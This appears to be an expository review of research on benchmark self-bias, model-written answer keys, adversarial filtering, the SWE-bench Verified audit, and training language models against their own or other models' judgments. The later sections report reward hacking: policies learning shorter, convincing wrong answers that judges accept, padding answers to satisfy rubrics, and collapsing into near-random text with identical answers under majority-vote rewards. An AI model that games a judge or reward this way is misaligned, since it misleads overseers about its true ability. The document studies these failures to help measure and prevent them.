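In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), Xu, Agrawal and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich measured benchmark self-bias, the advantage a model has on a test it wrote. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language in four languages with relatively little training data: Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. The prompt varied the topic, length and style to keep the texts diverse. All three models then translated every text into English, and the model that had written a text graded its translations from 1 to 6.

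The researchers turned the grades for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best, and averaged them. The self-bias of model i is

$$\text{bias}_i=\theta_{i,i}-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{o\neq i}\theta_{i,o}$$

where θ<sub>i,o</sub> is the average rank of model i on the test written by model o, and n is the number of models. A negative value means that a model ranks itself higher than the others rank it.

| Model ranked | On Gemini's test | On GPT's test | On Claude's test | Self-bias |
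|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

For Claude, the calculation is 1.123 minus the average of 1.564 and 1.782. The ranks in a column add up to much less than 6 because translations often tied. Claude came last on the other two models' tests. Every model came first on its own test, so a developer using one of these tests to find the best translator would have chosen the model that wrote it. Among the individual languages, the only exception was Gemini in Kurdish, where its bias was close to zero.

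Xu and colleagues then used MetricX-QE, a specialised translation metric that needs no reference translation, to do the grading, so the models only wrote the texts. The average self-bias was −0.124 for Gemini, −0.239 for GPT and −0.093 for Claude. Most of GPT's bias therefore remained, while most of Claude's disappeared.

The researchers conclude that writing and grading compound each other's bias, but their remaining experiment complicates this. When the models only graded, using translations of human-written texts, the bias was −0.302 for Gemini, −0.443 for GPT and −0.303 for Claude. For Gemini and GPT, this was more bias than writing and grading produced together. The texts were different, so the contribution of each role can't be found by subtracting these figures. Both roles produce bias, but only Claude's figures suggest that their effects add up.

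### Peer rankings in place of the truth

The formula treats the other models' rankings as correct, although those models favour themselves too. Suppose three models translate equally well. The first two each write a test that ranks its author 1.6 on average and the other two models 2.2. The third writes a fair test, which ranks all three 2.0 on average. The third model's self-bias is then 2.0 − 2.2 = −0.2, even though its test favours no model. Some of Claude's self-bias of −0.550 may likewise arise because the tests by Gemini and GPT favour their own authors.

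This can't explain the whole result, because the three tests each ranked a different model first, and at most one of them can have identified the best translator overall. The sizes of the individual biases are much less certain than the existence of bias. As with the preference leakage score, the comparison can't reveal an error that all three models share. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that human rankings would be a better standard, though it is hard to find many people who can judge translations from Bemba or Aymara.

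### Why a model does well on its own questions

The main cause of the bias can't be that models avoid sentences they can't translate, because the bias persisted when they wrote the texts without reference translations. The original prompt asked for both, which may encourage a model to avoid such sentences. Translations did score better under that prompt. On MetricX's error scale, the score for Gemini's Bemba texts fell from 8.49 to 2.73, though Claude's fell only from 4.07 to 3.89. But when the models wrote the texts alone, the bias in Bemba was −0.515 for Gemini, −0.253 for GPT and −0.763 for Claude, which was larger than before for two of the three models.

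Xu and colleagues put more weight on lack of variety. Each model's texts resembled one another, even on unrelated topics, more than they resembled the other models' texts. Gemini, GPT and Claude all used a narrower vocabulary than human writers did. At worst, the writing broke down into repetition, as it did in 22.3% of Gemini's texts in Bemba and Aymara, 5.8% of GPT's and none of Claude's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeated a single word dozens of times, but when Gemini translated it, it left out the repetition and finished the sentence sensibly. When the models translated Gemini's broken Bemba texts, 81% of Gemini's translations kept the repetition, compared with 87% of GPT's and 95% of Claude's.

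To test the explanation, the researchers sorted each model's 200 texts by similarity to the rest and compared three sets of 50. The table gives the average self-bias in Bemba and Aymara.

| Texts and grader | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least varied, MetricX | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| Random, MetricX | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Most varied, MetricX | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |
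| Least varied, the author | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| Random, the author | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| Most varied, the author | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

Variety in the texts clearly matters when a separate metric is used for grading. Xu and colleagues base their claim on the contrast between the most and least varied texts, but a developer would otherwise use a random set, so the random set in the middle rows is the better comparison. More varied texts do little to correct a biased grader. When the model that wrote the texts also did the grading, choosing varied texts helped Gemini but made almost no difference to GPT or Claude.

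The researchers also link the bias to how well a model writes the language. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, every bias was between −0.15 and +0.14. On open-ended chatbot questions in English and Korean, the biases of Gemini and Claude were small. But GPT's was about −0.2 in English, Korean and Bemba, so poor command of the language can't be the whole explanation. A small bias also doesn't always mean that the test is fair. In Chinese-to-English translation, every model's average grade was above 5.5 out of 6, which left hardly any room for a bias to show.

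### Tests with answer keys

Many model-written tests have an answer key, unlike translation, which has no single right answer. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured models' self-bias on such tests. They divided a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, first on the model's own test and then on a human-written benchmark, and subtracted the second ratio from the first. A model that matches the group's average on the human benchmark but scores 1.1 times the average on its own test has a self-bias of 0.1.

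Across seven models, the average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Further experiments with three subjects and two ways of generating questions gave averages between 0.08 and 0.14. The human benchmarks were an imperfect basis for comparison, because a statistical check suggested that two of the seven models had trained on data from the mathematics benchmark and four on data from the language understanding benchmark. Such contamination raises a model's score on the human test, which makes its self-bias look smaller than it is.

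Yuan and colleagues then changed one part of the test at a time.

| What came from the model under test | Bias in mathematics | Bias in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording of human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Only the choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Only the answer key to human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The second row is the least certain because OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered the questions, which people should have done. The answer key accounts for 67% of the three biases combined in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The three effects overlap and add up to more than the total self-bias, so these percentages are not exact shares of that total.

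A short proof explains why the key matters so much. Let p<sub>i</sub>(y | x) be the probability that model i gives answer y to question x, and let there be T models. Compare the models' average agreement with their own keys, E<sub>self</sub>, with their average agreement with a key from a randomly chosen model, E<sub>any</sub>. The difference is

$$E_{\text{self}}-E_{\text{any}}=\frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\sum_{y}\big[p_i(y\mid x)-p_j(y\mid x)\big]^2\;\ge\;0$$

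The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and it grows as the models' answers diverge. The correct answer doesn't appear in the formula, so the increase is in the models' agreement with themselves.

The proof concerns the average, so a particular model can still score lower on its own key than on another model's. This can happen when a model answers inconsistently, because it then gains little from writing the key. Suppose one model chooses option A 90% of the time, another chooses it 60% of the time, and option B is the only alternative. The second model would agree with its own key 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) and with the first model's key 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1).

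### Whether wrong keys hurt every model equally

Some benchmark builders accept that a model-written answer key contains mistakes but argue that these don't change how models rank. Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* about a set of 57,750 engineering questions with model-written reference answers. They write that errors in those answers "affect all models equally". That depends on how often each model makes the same mistakes as the key.

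For questions with a single right answer, let w be the share of wrong keys, A<sub>i</sub> the accuracy of model i on the correctly keyed questions, and m<sub>i</sub> the share of wrong keys that it matches. Its score is

$$S_i=(1-w)A_i+w\,m_i$$

Suppose 10% of the answer keys are wrong, and two models get 82% and 80% of the correctly keyed questions right. If both match 5% of the wrong keys, they score 74.3% and 72.5%. If the weaker model is related to the key's author and matches 40% of the wrong keys, it scores 76.0% and ranks above the stronger one. With these figures, the order reverses when the weaker model matches wrong keys more than 18 percentage points more often than the stronger one.

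The defence is therefore sound when errors in the answer key are random slips, such as a mistyped option letter, because no model is especially likely to repeat them. It is also reasonable when the gap between the models is wide or when no model related to the one that wrote the test is taking it. For example, the tests in the translation study all ranked three open models, Gemma 3, Mistral Large and Qwen 3, in the same order. The defence fails when models related to the one that wrote the test score close to other models. Yuan and colleagues' results are strong evidence against it, because replacing only the answer key produced most of the self-bias.

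In the engineering benchmark, GPT-5 Mini wrote the questions and reference answers. GPT-5 came first with 4.48 out of 5, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.31 and DeepSeek V3.1 with 4.30. Three judges from different companies, one of them GPT-4.1 Mini, compared each answer with the reference. Naser and colleagues argue that the author, the contestants and the judges "share no training pipeline", but OpenAI made a model in each group. The ranking hardly changed from judge to judge, which is good evidence against a bias in one judge. This agreement provides little evidence about the reference answers, because all three judges used the same ones.

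Naser and colleagues also try to put an upper limit on the number of wrong reference answers. They reason that if a reference is wrong, the three leading models will probably answer correctly and lose marks for disagreeing with it. The leading models scored 3 or lower on only 1.7% of the questions, and the paper treats this figure as an upper bound on such errors. But wrong references could be more common than that, because a mistake that the leading models share with GPT-5 Mini would earn them high marks. They could also be less common, since some of the 1.7% may be hard questions with correct references. GPT-5 may well deserve its first place, but only an outside check of the references could show how much of its score reflects engineering ability and how much reflects agreement with GPT-5 Mini. Naser and colleagues plan to have experts check a sample.

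### Keeping the questions that a model fails

Benchmark builders who want harder questions than a model or a crowd of volunteers would normally produce can use adversarial filtering, which keeps only the candidate questions that one or more reference models get wrong. Experts wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic benchmark released in 2025, and only those that several leading models had failed went on to human review.

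The reference model scores zero on the filtered test because the builder keeps only the questions it got wrong. Suppose it answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, leaving 200 in the test. An unrelated model with the same accuracy and independent errors would get 160 of those right, or 80%. An equally accurate model from the same family might get only 40 right, or 20%. Filtering therefore penalises the reference model and its relatives, which is the opposite of the bias in model-written tests, where the author and its relatives are favoured.

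Part of the penalty is bad luck and disappears on a second attempt. Suppose the reference model always answers 700 questions correctly, has an even chance on another 200 and never solves the last 100. In one run it fails about 100 of the uncertain questions and all 100 of the unsolvable ones, and these roughly 200 failures make up the filtered test. If the model takes that test, it will get about 50 questions right, so its score will rise from 0% to about 25% without any improvement in the model.

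Filtering out the questions that a reference model answers correctly also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 keys are wrong and that the reference model never matches a wrong key. If the model gets 80% of the other 950 questions right, the filtered test has 240 questions: the 190 it fails and the 50 with wrong keys. The keys are then wrong for 21% of the test, and a perfect model would score 79%. If the reference model has 95% accuracy, about half of the remaining keys are wrong, and a perfect model would score 49%. Filtering with a more accurate model therefore makes the test measure agreement with mistakes to a greater degree, unless people check every remaining key.

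Phang and colleagues (2021) found in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* that the ranking of models could change with the choice of reference model, and that the filter they studied favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed.

### Keeping the questions that stronger models pass

A newer kind of filter makes a test agree with an expected ranking of models. In *TimeSeriesExamAgent*, Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes exams about heart recordings, share prices and weather data. A model writes question templates as small programs, each of which selects data and computes the answer. The system checks that the program runs, has another model review it, and then gives the template's questions to models of different strength. If the weaker models do better than the stronger ones, the system permanently discards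 the template. It keeps a template that every model fails, since the questions may be difficult.

Discarding templates on which a stronger model does worse than a weaker one is sensible, because in such cases the key is often wrong or the question ambiguous. But stronger models really do perform worse on some questions, and the filter removes those too. It can also create a gap between equally good models by chance. If two models each have a 45% chance of answering any question correctly, and one is labelled "stronger", the "weaker" one will do better on about 38% of templates with five questions each. After the system discards these templates, the "stronger" model leads by about 20 percentage points on the remaining questions. That lead would disappear on new questions from the same templates, so builders need to run the filter and the final test on different questions.

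GPT-5 beat its predecessor GPT-4o on all five of Gwiazda and colleagues' datasets, which they take as confirmation that the exams distinguish between models of different ability. This is weak confirmation, because the filter had already removed templates that favoured weaker models. Even with this filter, the much smaller Gemma 3 27B outscored GPT-5 on one set of heart recordings, 51.7% to 45.0%.

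They also report that the choice of question writer introduces no bias, because a panel of judges gave similar quality ratings to questions by Claude 4 and by DeepSeek V3.2. The judges rated how clear and relevant the questions were. To measure benchmark self-bias, Claude and DeepSeek would have to take each other's exams as well as their own, but neither was among the six models in the main results.

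### Correcting only the failures

Once a benchmark is in use, people usually start to doubt its answer key when a good model gets a question wrong. Checking the questions the model was marked wrong on is an efficient way to find errors in the key, for the same reason that filtering concentrates them. But this misses every question where the model gives the same wrong answer as the key.

In a hypothetical example, a model with a true accuracy of 80% takes a 1,000-question test in which 100 answer keys are wrong. It correctly answers 720 of the 900 questions with correct keys and 80 of the 100 with wrong keys. On 8 of the other 20 questions with wrong keys, its wrong answer matches the key. The test therefore marks 728 answers as correct, for a score of 72.8%. Experts then re-check every question the model failed and repair the 92 wrong keys among them. The model gains credit for its 80 correct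 answers and keeps credit for the 8 wrong answers that matched the key, so its score rises to 80.8%.

The repair reduced the error from 7.2 points to 0.8. If the experts make no mistakes, the new score can no longer be too low, because it equals the true accuracy plus the share of questions on which the model matches a wrong key.

The result is worse if a related model wrote the answer key. The second column of the table describes a model with the same true accuracy that gives the key's wrong answer on 60 of the 100 wrongly keyed questions.

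| | Few shared errors | Many shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right on 900 correctly keyed questions | 720 | 760 |
| Right on 100 wrongly keyed questions | 80 | 40 |
| Matches the wrong key | 8 | 60 |
| True accuracy | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Original score | 72.8% | 82.0% |
| Score after repairs to marked failures | 80.8% | 86.0% |

In the second case, the original score was only 2 points too high because two kinds of error partly cancelled out. The repair removed the errors that hurt the model and left those that helped it, so the score is now 6 points too high, and the test would have become less accurate even though the experts were honest and competent.

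Rankings can change too. Suppose a second model has the same figures as the first column, but it matches a different eight wrong keys and is right on the eight that the first model matched. Because the experts look only at the first model's failures, they repair the wrong keys that the second model matched but not the eight that mark its correct answers as wrong. The second model then scores 79.2% and the first 80.8%, although they are equally accurate.

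Having experts also check 100 randomly chosen marked successes would show how much this matters. They would find about one wrong key in the first case and about seven in the second.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether models can fix real problems in twelve open-source Python projects. A fix counts as correct if it passes the project's tests, which the model can't see. Some of these tests fail before the fix and must pass after it, and others check that the rest of the program still works. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers for each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. This review didn't depend on whether a particular model had solved a problem, so it could in principle find both tests that were too strict and tests that were too lenient.

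For its 2026 audit, *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI used its model o3's results to choose which problems to examine. It selected the 138 that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team confirmed any fault they reported. The review found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected working fixes.

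The audit gives strong evidence that many failures on this benchmark were not the models' fault. It also shows that an executable test can be a poor reference even after three experts have approved it. But the 59.4% rate, about 82 problems or 16% of the 500, applies only to persistent failures, where faulty problems are likely to be more common. The overall share of faulty problems could be higher than 16%, because the audit left out the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably, and tests that accept broken fixes would most likely be found there.

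This gap would matter if someone tried to repair the benchmark by deleting the 82 faulty problems. If a model passed 400 of the 500 problems and failed all 82 faulty ones, the deletion would raise its score from 80% to 95.7% (400 of 418). But if 20 of its passes were incorrect fixes that passed lenient tests, the correct score would be 90.9% (380 of 418). OpenAI avoided this problem by abandoning the benchmark. It recommended that developers report results on SWE-bench Pro while OpenAI builds new tests.

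## Experiments that train a model against its own judgments

Researchers study how a judge's errors affect a policy by training the policy on the judge's verdicts and also scoring it with a check they don't use in training.

### Self-play on school arithmetic

Zhou ran this experiment on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. In the main version, the model Qwen3-4B was both policy and judge. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 training problems and scored them without seeing the answer key. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same problem and trained the model to make the accepted ones more likely. The hidden check compared the policy's final number with the answer key on 1,319 test problems.

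Before training, the judge accepted 71.6% of the test answers, although only 20.9% were correct. After training, it accepted 93.8% on average over three runs, and 20.2% were correct. In longer runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy stayed flat.

After self-play, the accuracy measured by the judge was 73.5 points higher than the true accuracy. About 51 points of that gap existed before training, so self-play added only about 23. Even before training, the accuracy measured by the judge was more than three times the true accuracy.

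Training changed both the model's answers and its judging. To separate the two effects, Zhou had the untrained model judge wrong answers from before and after training, on a subset of 128 problems. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The accepted errors were shorter on average and no more elaborate, with a clean layout and wrong arithmetic.

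In a control run, Zhou used the answer key as the reward and kept everything else the same. The gap moved by less than one point and accuracy rose by about three, whereas the judge's reward had raised acceptance by 14 points. The control shows that the judge's verdicts caused the inflation. Even perfect labels added only about three points of accuracy in such short training, so the flat accuracy under the judge's reward is weak evidence that a judge can never teach a model anything.

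### Judges that took no part in the training

A policy might learn tricks that work on only one judge. Zhou tested this by having other models judge the answers, and the table shows how many wrong answers each accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
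| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The policy never received a verdict from Llama or Gemma, so it can't have learned their weaknesses. The strict panel's 55% is the lowest of the three runs, which averaged 65%. But the panel already passed 44% before training, and Llama's acceptance rate rose by only nine points. A judge from another family was therefore harder to mislead, but still a poor check.

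When Zhou trained a model by rewarding only answers that all three judges on the panel accepted, the share of wrong answers passing the panel rose from 41% to 73%, while true accuracy didn't change. The share of wrong answers accepted by Qwen3-14B, a larger model that had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

### Having the judge answer first

When the prompt told the judge to solve the problem before scoring, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing, with the policy's answer still in view, and the false-positive rate fell to 1.2%. That is about one wrong answer accepted on 128 problems, but a larger test supports the result. When the judge solved all 1,319 test problems without seeing the policy's answers and accepted only those that matched its own, it passed about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the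 correct ones.

This method also worked as a reward. In three training runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method kept the score accurate, but the policy's arithmetic accuracy stayed essentially flat.

The judge had an unusual advantage in these experiments because it could reason, while Zhou had switched off the policy's reasoning to keep its accuracy low on easy problems. If both could reason freely, agreement between their answers would mostly measure the model's consistency.

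Some of the improvement may also come from extra reasoning. The standard judge's output format put the score before the explanation. In a later replication, the standard judge could write up to 256 tokens (short pieces of text), while the judge that solved the problems had reasoning switched on and a limit of 2,048. A fairer comparison would let the standard judge reason at the same length.

Writing its own solution first doesn't help a judge that can't solve the problem. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and let a judge choose among them, with no training. When the same model was the judge, the gap between its acceptance rate and the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests was 20 points with one program to choose from and 59 points with 16. Having this judge write its own solution first widened the gap to 64 points, because most of its solutions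 were wrong. For the larger Qwen3-8B, writing a solution first reduced the gap from 38 points to 23.

### When the inflation shrinks or disappears

When Zhou let the policy reason normally, its accuracy before training was between 76% and 88%, and the judge overstated its accuracy after training by a smaller margin, 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions that invite common misconceptions, the judge instead understated accuracy by about four points.

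The judge itself was still unreliable. In one run with ordinary reasoning, it accepted 54% of the wrong answers, and the final gap was only 8.6 points because the policy made few mistakes.

The inflation also depends on chance. Gemma-3-12B was both policy and judge in five runs that differed only in their random seed. Acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of them and didn't rise in the other two. A developer who happened to get one of those two might conclude that the recipe was safe.

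### Stronger judges and apparent learning

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, kept the judges separate from the policy and never changed their weights. The study used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K in twelve combinations of policy and judge. The judges answered yes or no without written reasoning. The table gives six of the results for the smaller policy on 200 test problems.

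| Judge | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after 150 steps | Answers accepted, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 33% | 2% | 62% to 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33% | 9% | 68% to 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33% | 25% | 57% to 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% | 33% | 47% to 58% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 33% | 21% | 59% to 94% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 33% | 30% | 60% to 88% |

With the weakest judges, the policy nearly lost the ability to solve the problems while its score approached 100%. Zhou's practical ceiling on the gap between score and accuracy, one minus the starting accuracy, would have been 67 points here, but with OLMo-2 1B the gap reached about 98 because accuracy fell. Even the best judge, Qwen2.5 7B, accepted some obvious mistakes. In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy got every earlier step right but added these up to get 31 instead of 41, and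 the judge accepted the answer.

Wang measured how deeply a judge was misled with

$$h=\frac{\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_0}{1-\text{FPR}_0}$$

where FPR<sub>0</sub> is the false-positive rate before training. A value of 1 means that the judge has come to accept every wrong answer. Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers at the start ended with lower values, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across the twelve combinations. Within a family, the larger judge did better. Families differed a great deal, however. With the smaller policy, h settled at 0.37 for the 7B Qwen judge, 0.67 for the 8B Llama and 0.85 for the 7B OLMo.

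Another theory is that the outcome depends on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's. Wang's results give this little support. The 3B judge had a bigger advantage over the smaller policy than the 7B judge had over the larger one, yet h passed 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner with the 3B judge. But twelve combinations with two to four runs each are too few to distinguish statistically between the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the study provides little evidence about weak judges supervising much stronger models.

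In eleven of the twelve combinations, the policy's training answers became more accurate early in the run. Wang attributes much of this rise to "sampling sharpening". A model normally picks each word partly at random, so it can miss its most likely answer. Training can make it give that answer more often without changing which answer is most likely. After 50 steps with the 3B judge, the larger policy's accuracy had risen by 23 points when it sampled at random, but by only 3.5 points (95% interval −2.4 to 9.4) when it always took the most likely word.

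The 23-point gain is a real improvement for someone who receives one sampled answer, but a developer could have had most of it without any training by turning off random sampling. When the policy always took the most likely word, no combination gained more than four points on average. Training with the answer key raised the larger policy's accuracy on this measure by 5.4 points but gave no clear gain for the smaller policy, so the judge can't be the only reason for the smaller policy's lack of progress.

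Wang discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 did all the computations and wrote the manuscript, but the accuracy figures come from GSM8K's answer key, which doesn't depend on Claude's judgment.

### Rubrics as the training reward

Open-ended tasks rarely have an answer key, so experiments on rubric rewards usually compare a weaker training judge with stronger ones. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. They used GPT-4o-mini as the weaker training judge and gpt-oss-120b as the stronger one. They kept a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 out of training.

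At each checkpoint, 25 steps apart, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had begun to mark as satisfied since the previous one. With the weaker judge on medical questions, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% at the first checkpoint to 65% by the end. On science questions, it rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% in both fields and showed no upward trend.

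Most of the false credits came from ordinary careless reading. The judge accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, assumed something the answer hadn't stated, or gave credit for a related topic. For example, if a criterion required both a safe dose and a question about blood thinners, the judge might award the points for the dose alone. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, in nearly the same proportions.

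The reference panel is not fully independent of the training judges, because it includes OpenAI models and so do both judges. HealthBench is a better check because physicians wrote its criteria, although models usually apply them. The policy trained with the weaker judge peaked on HealthBench at 0.293 after 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. Training on the stronger judge's judgments was therefore successful, since the improvement carried over to criteria not used in training.

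Yet the same stronger-judge policy looked worse when the reference models compared whole answers without the rubrics. They preferred the untrained model's medical answers on 78.4% of questions, although they preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% when given the rubrics. On a seven-point scale, training had improved completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Length bias can't easily explain the preference for the untrained model's shorter answers, because judges usually favour longer ones.

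Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics are the cause. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A policy can gain points by adding facts, warnings and headings, while losing few for a new false statement. HealthBench has a similar imbalance, with 76% of its weight on things an answer should contain, which may be why its scores kept rising. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by training a policy on rebalanced rubrics. They also ran each configuration only once, and no physician compared the whole answers.

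These rubrics stayed the same throughout training, unlike those in EVOLM. Changing a rubric during training could add the missing penalties, but it could also remove criteria that the policy fails. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that revises criteria in response to the policy's errors while keeping the original rubric's intended requirements, which should guard against such removals.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) argues for tracking scores from both the training judge and a stronger judge over time, because a fixed bias in either judge can't make one set of scores rise while the other falls. An error that both judges share could still make both sets rise.

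### A smaller gain under a second judge

Differences between judges are harder to interpret when the gain is small. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to follow complicated instructions, with Gemini 3 Flash judging its responses against expert-written criteria. They evaluated ten checkpoints on 81 held-out prompts and reported the best one. Under Gemini's grading, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, a gain of 0.039. When GPT-5.4-mini graded the untrained model and the same checkpoint, the gain was 0.023 and not statistically significant (p = 0.243).

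Rao and Callison-Burch generated new answers for the second comparison, so both the answers and the judge changed, and the missing 0.016 may not all have come from pleasing Gemini. The checkpoint had been chosen partly because its first set of answers happened to score well, so a new set would probably show a smaller gain even with Gemini as the grader. GPT-5.4-mini may also use a narrower range of scores. Having it grade the saved answers would have removed the difference between samples, and choosing the checkpoint on other prompts would have removed the selection effect. Rao and Callison-Burch call the check inconclusive.

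Some results suggested that this policy had not simply learned to score well with its judge. Its answers became a third shorter, and on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions, scores did not decline for eight of nine instruction types. The improvement on IFEval wasn't statistically significant either.

### Rewards from a majority vote

A model can also supply its own reward without judging any particular answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model write 32 answers to each mathematics problem and treated the most common final answer as correct. Answers that matched it earned a reward of 1 and all others earned 0, so the method needs problems but no answer key.

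Training a model on its own most common answers can improve its accuracy because the most common answer is usually more accurate than a single random sample. Suppose the most common answer is correct on 60 of 100 problems and appears in half of the samples for each. On the other 40, the most common answer is wrong, and the correct one appears in a fifth of the samples. A randomly sampled answer is then correct 38% of the time. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60%, even though the most common answer hasn't changed on any problem.

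The same training removes the correct answer from the model's responses to the other 40 problems. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without an answer key and tested it on three sets of competition problems that weren't in the training data. At its peak, the method roughly doubled the model's accuracy. With two of the three training sets, it essentially matched the best results of reinforcement learning with correct answers. With the third, a harder collection of about 17,000 problems called DAPO, it reached 75% of the accuracy that training with correct answers eventually produced.

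Some of that gain is probably the sharpening that Wang describes, because the researchers averaged accuracy over sampled answers. In a second experiment, they trained the model on the test questions without the answers, an approach known as test-time reinforcement learning. Majority votes were somewhat more accurate after this training than before. Voting already removes most of the random variation between samples, so the model's preferred answer must have changed from wrong to right on some problems, which sharpening alone would not explain.

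### The later collapse

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. This earns the maximum reward, because 32 identical answers always agree with their own majority. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH, one of the two easier training sets, when training continued beyond two passes through the data.

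Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay this collapse. The simplest was to stop training when performance peaked, which they detected using correct answers for 1% of the DAPO problems. Another was to compute every majority answer once, from the untrained model, and never update it. The policy then gets almost no reward for giving the same answer to every problem, because the labels no longer change with it. Training was much more stable than with updated labels, and the results were about as good. For these mathematics problems, updating the labels along with the policy brought risk and little benefit, contrary to Li and colleagues' argument for evolving rubrics.

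The third way was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. Selecting them by how often the model's own answers matched required no answer key, and the model kept improving over three passes through the data. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained on the whole collection with correct answers. The majority answer is most likely to be right on easy problems, so fewer false labels enter the training. The drawback is that the model gets no practice on the problems it most needs to learn.

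Accuracy did not collapse when the researchers trained on a test of only 30 problems. The model settled on one answer for nearly every problem, and once all 32 samples agree, they receive the same reward and the model has nothing more to learn from them. The researchers suspect that a large training set is more dangerous because new problems keep pushing the model towards a shortcut that works on all of them.

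Some methods skip the vote and reward the model for being confident, either by assigning a high probability to its own words or by spreading its probability over fewer possible continuations. Researchers have reported gains from such rewards, but a confident wrong answer can earn as much as a confident right one. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which studies when majority votes can replace correct labels, says that the conditions under which label-free training works are still unsettled.

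### What separates success from failure

The majority-vote results suggest that a model's own verdicts need to be right more often than wrong on the problems it trains on. The verdicts must also stay right as training changes the model, which is why fixed labels and early stopping helped. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for properties of the model itself that make such training work. They trained Qwen and Llama models in three settings, using very few examples, partly false labels, or rewards the models generated themselves. Qwen models improved on new mathematics and science problems in all three. Llama models generally did not, and neither did Qwen models on graph problems, which are rare in pre-training data.

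A training reward that levelled off quickly was a useful warning. In runs with only eight training problems and correct labels, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to come close to its highest reward, and by then it had gained 29.7 points on the MATH-500 test. Llama-3.2-3B took only 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorising its training problems. Its written reasoning often failed to support its final answer. They could measure this property before reinforcement learning began, and it predicted which models would fail, whereas the variety of a model's answers did not.

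A comparison of two model families can't show which of their differences matters, so the researchers also changed the Llama model. They first fine-tuned its pre-trained version on worked examples with explicit reasoning. After that, it improved on new problems in all three settings. Fine-tuning on only the final solutions to the same problems didn't have this effect. Extra pre-training on mathematics strengthened the results but couldn't replace the examples of reasoning. This is good evidence that self-generated rewards work better when a model already reasons before answering, although it covers only mathematics.

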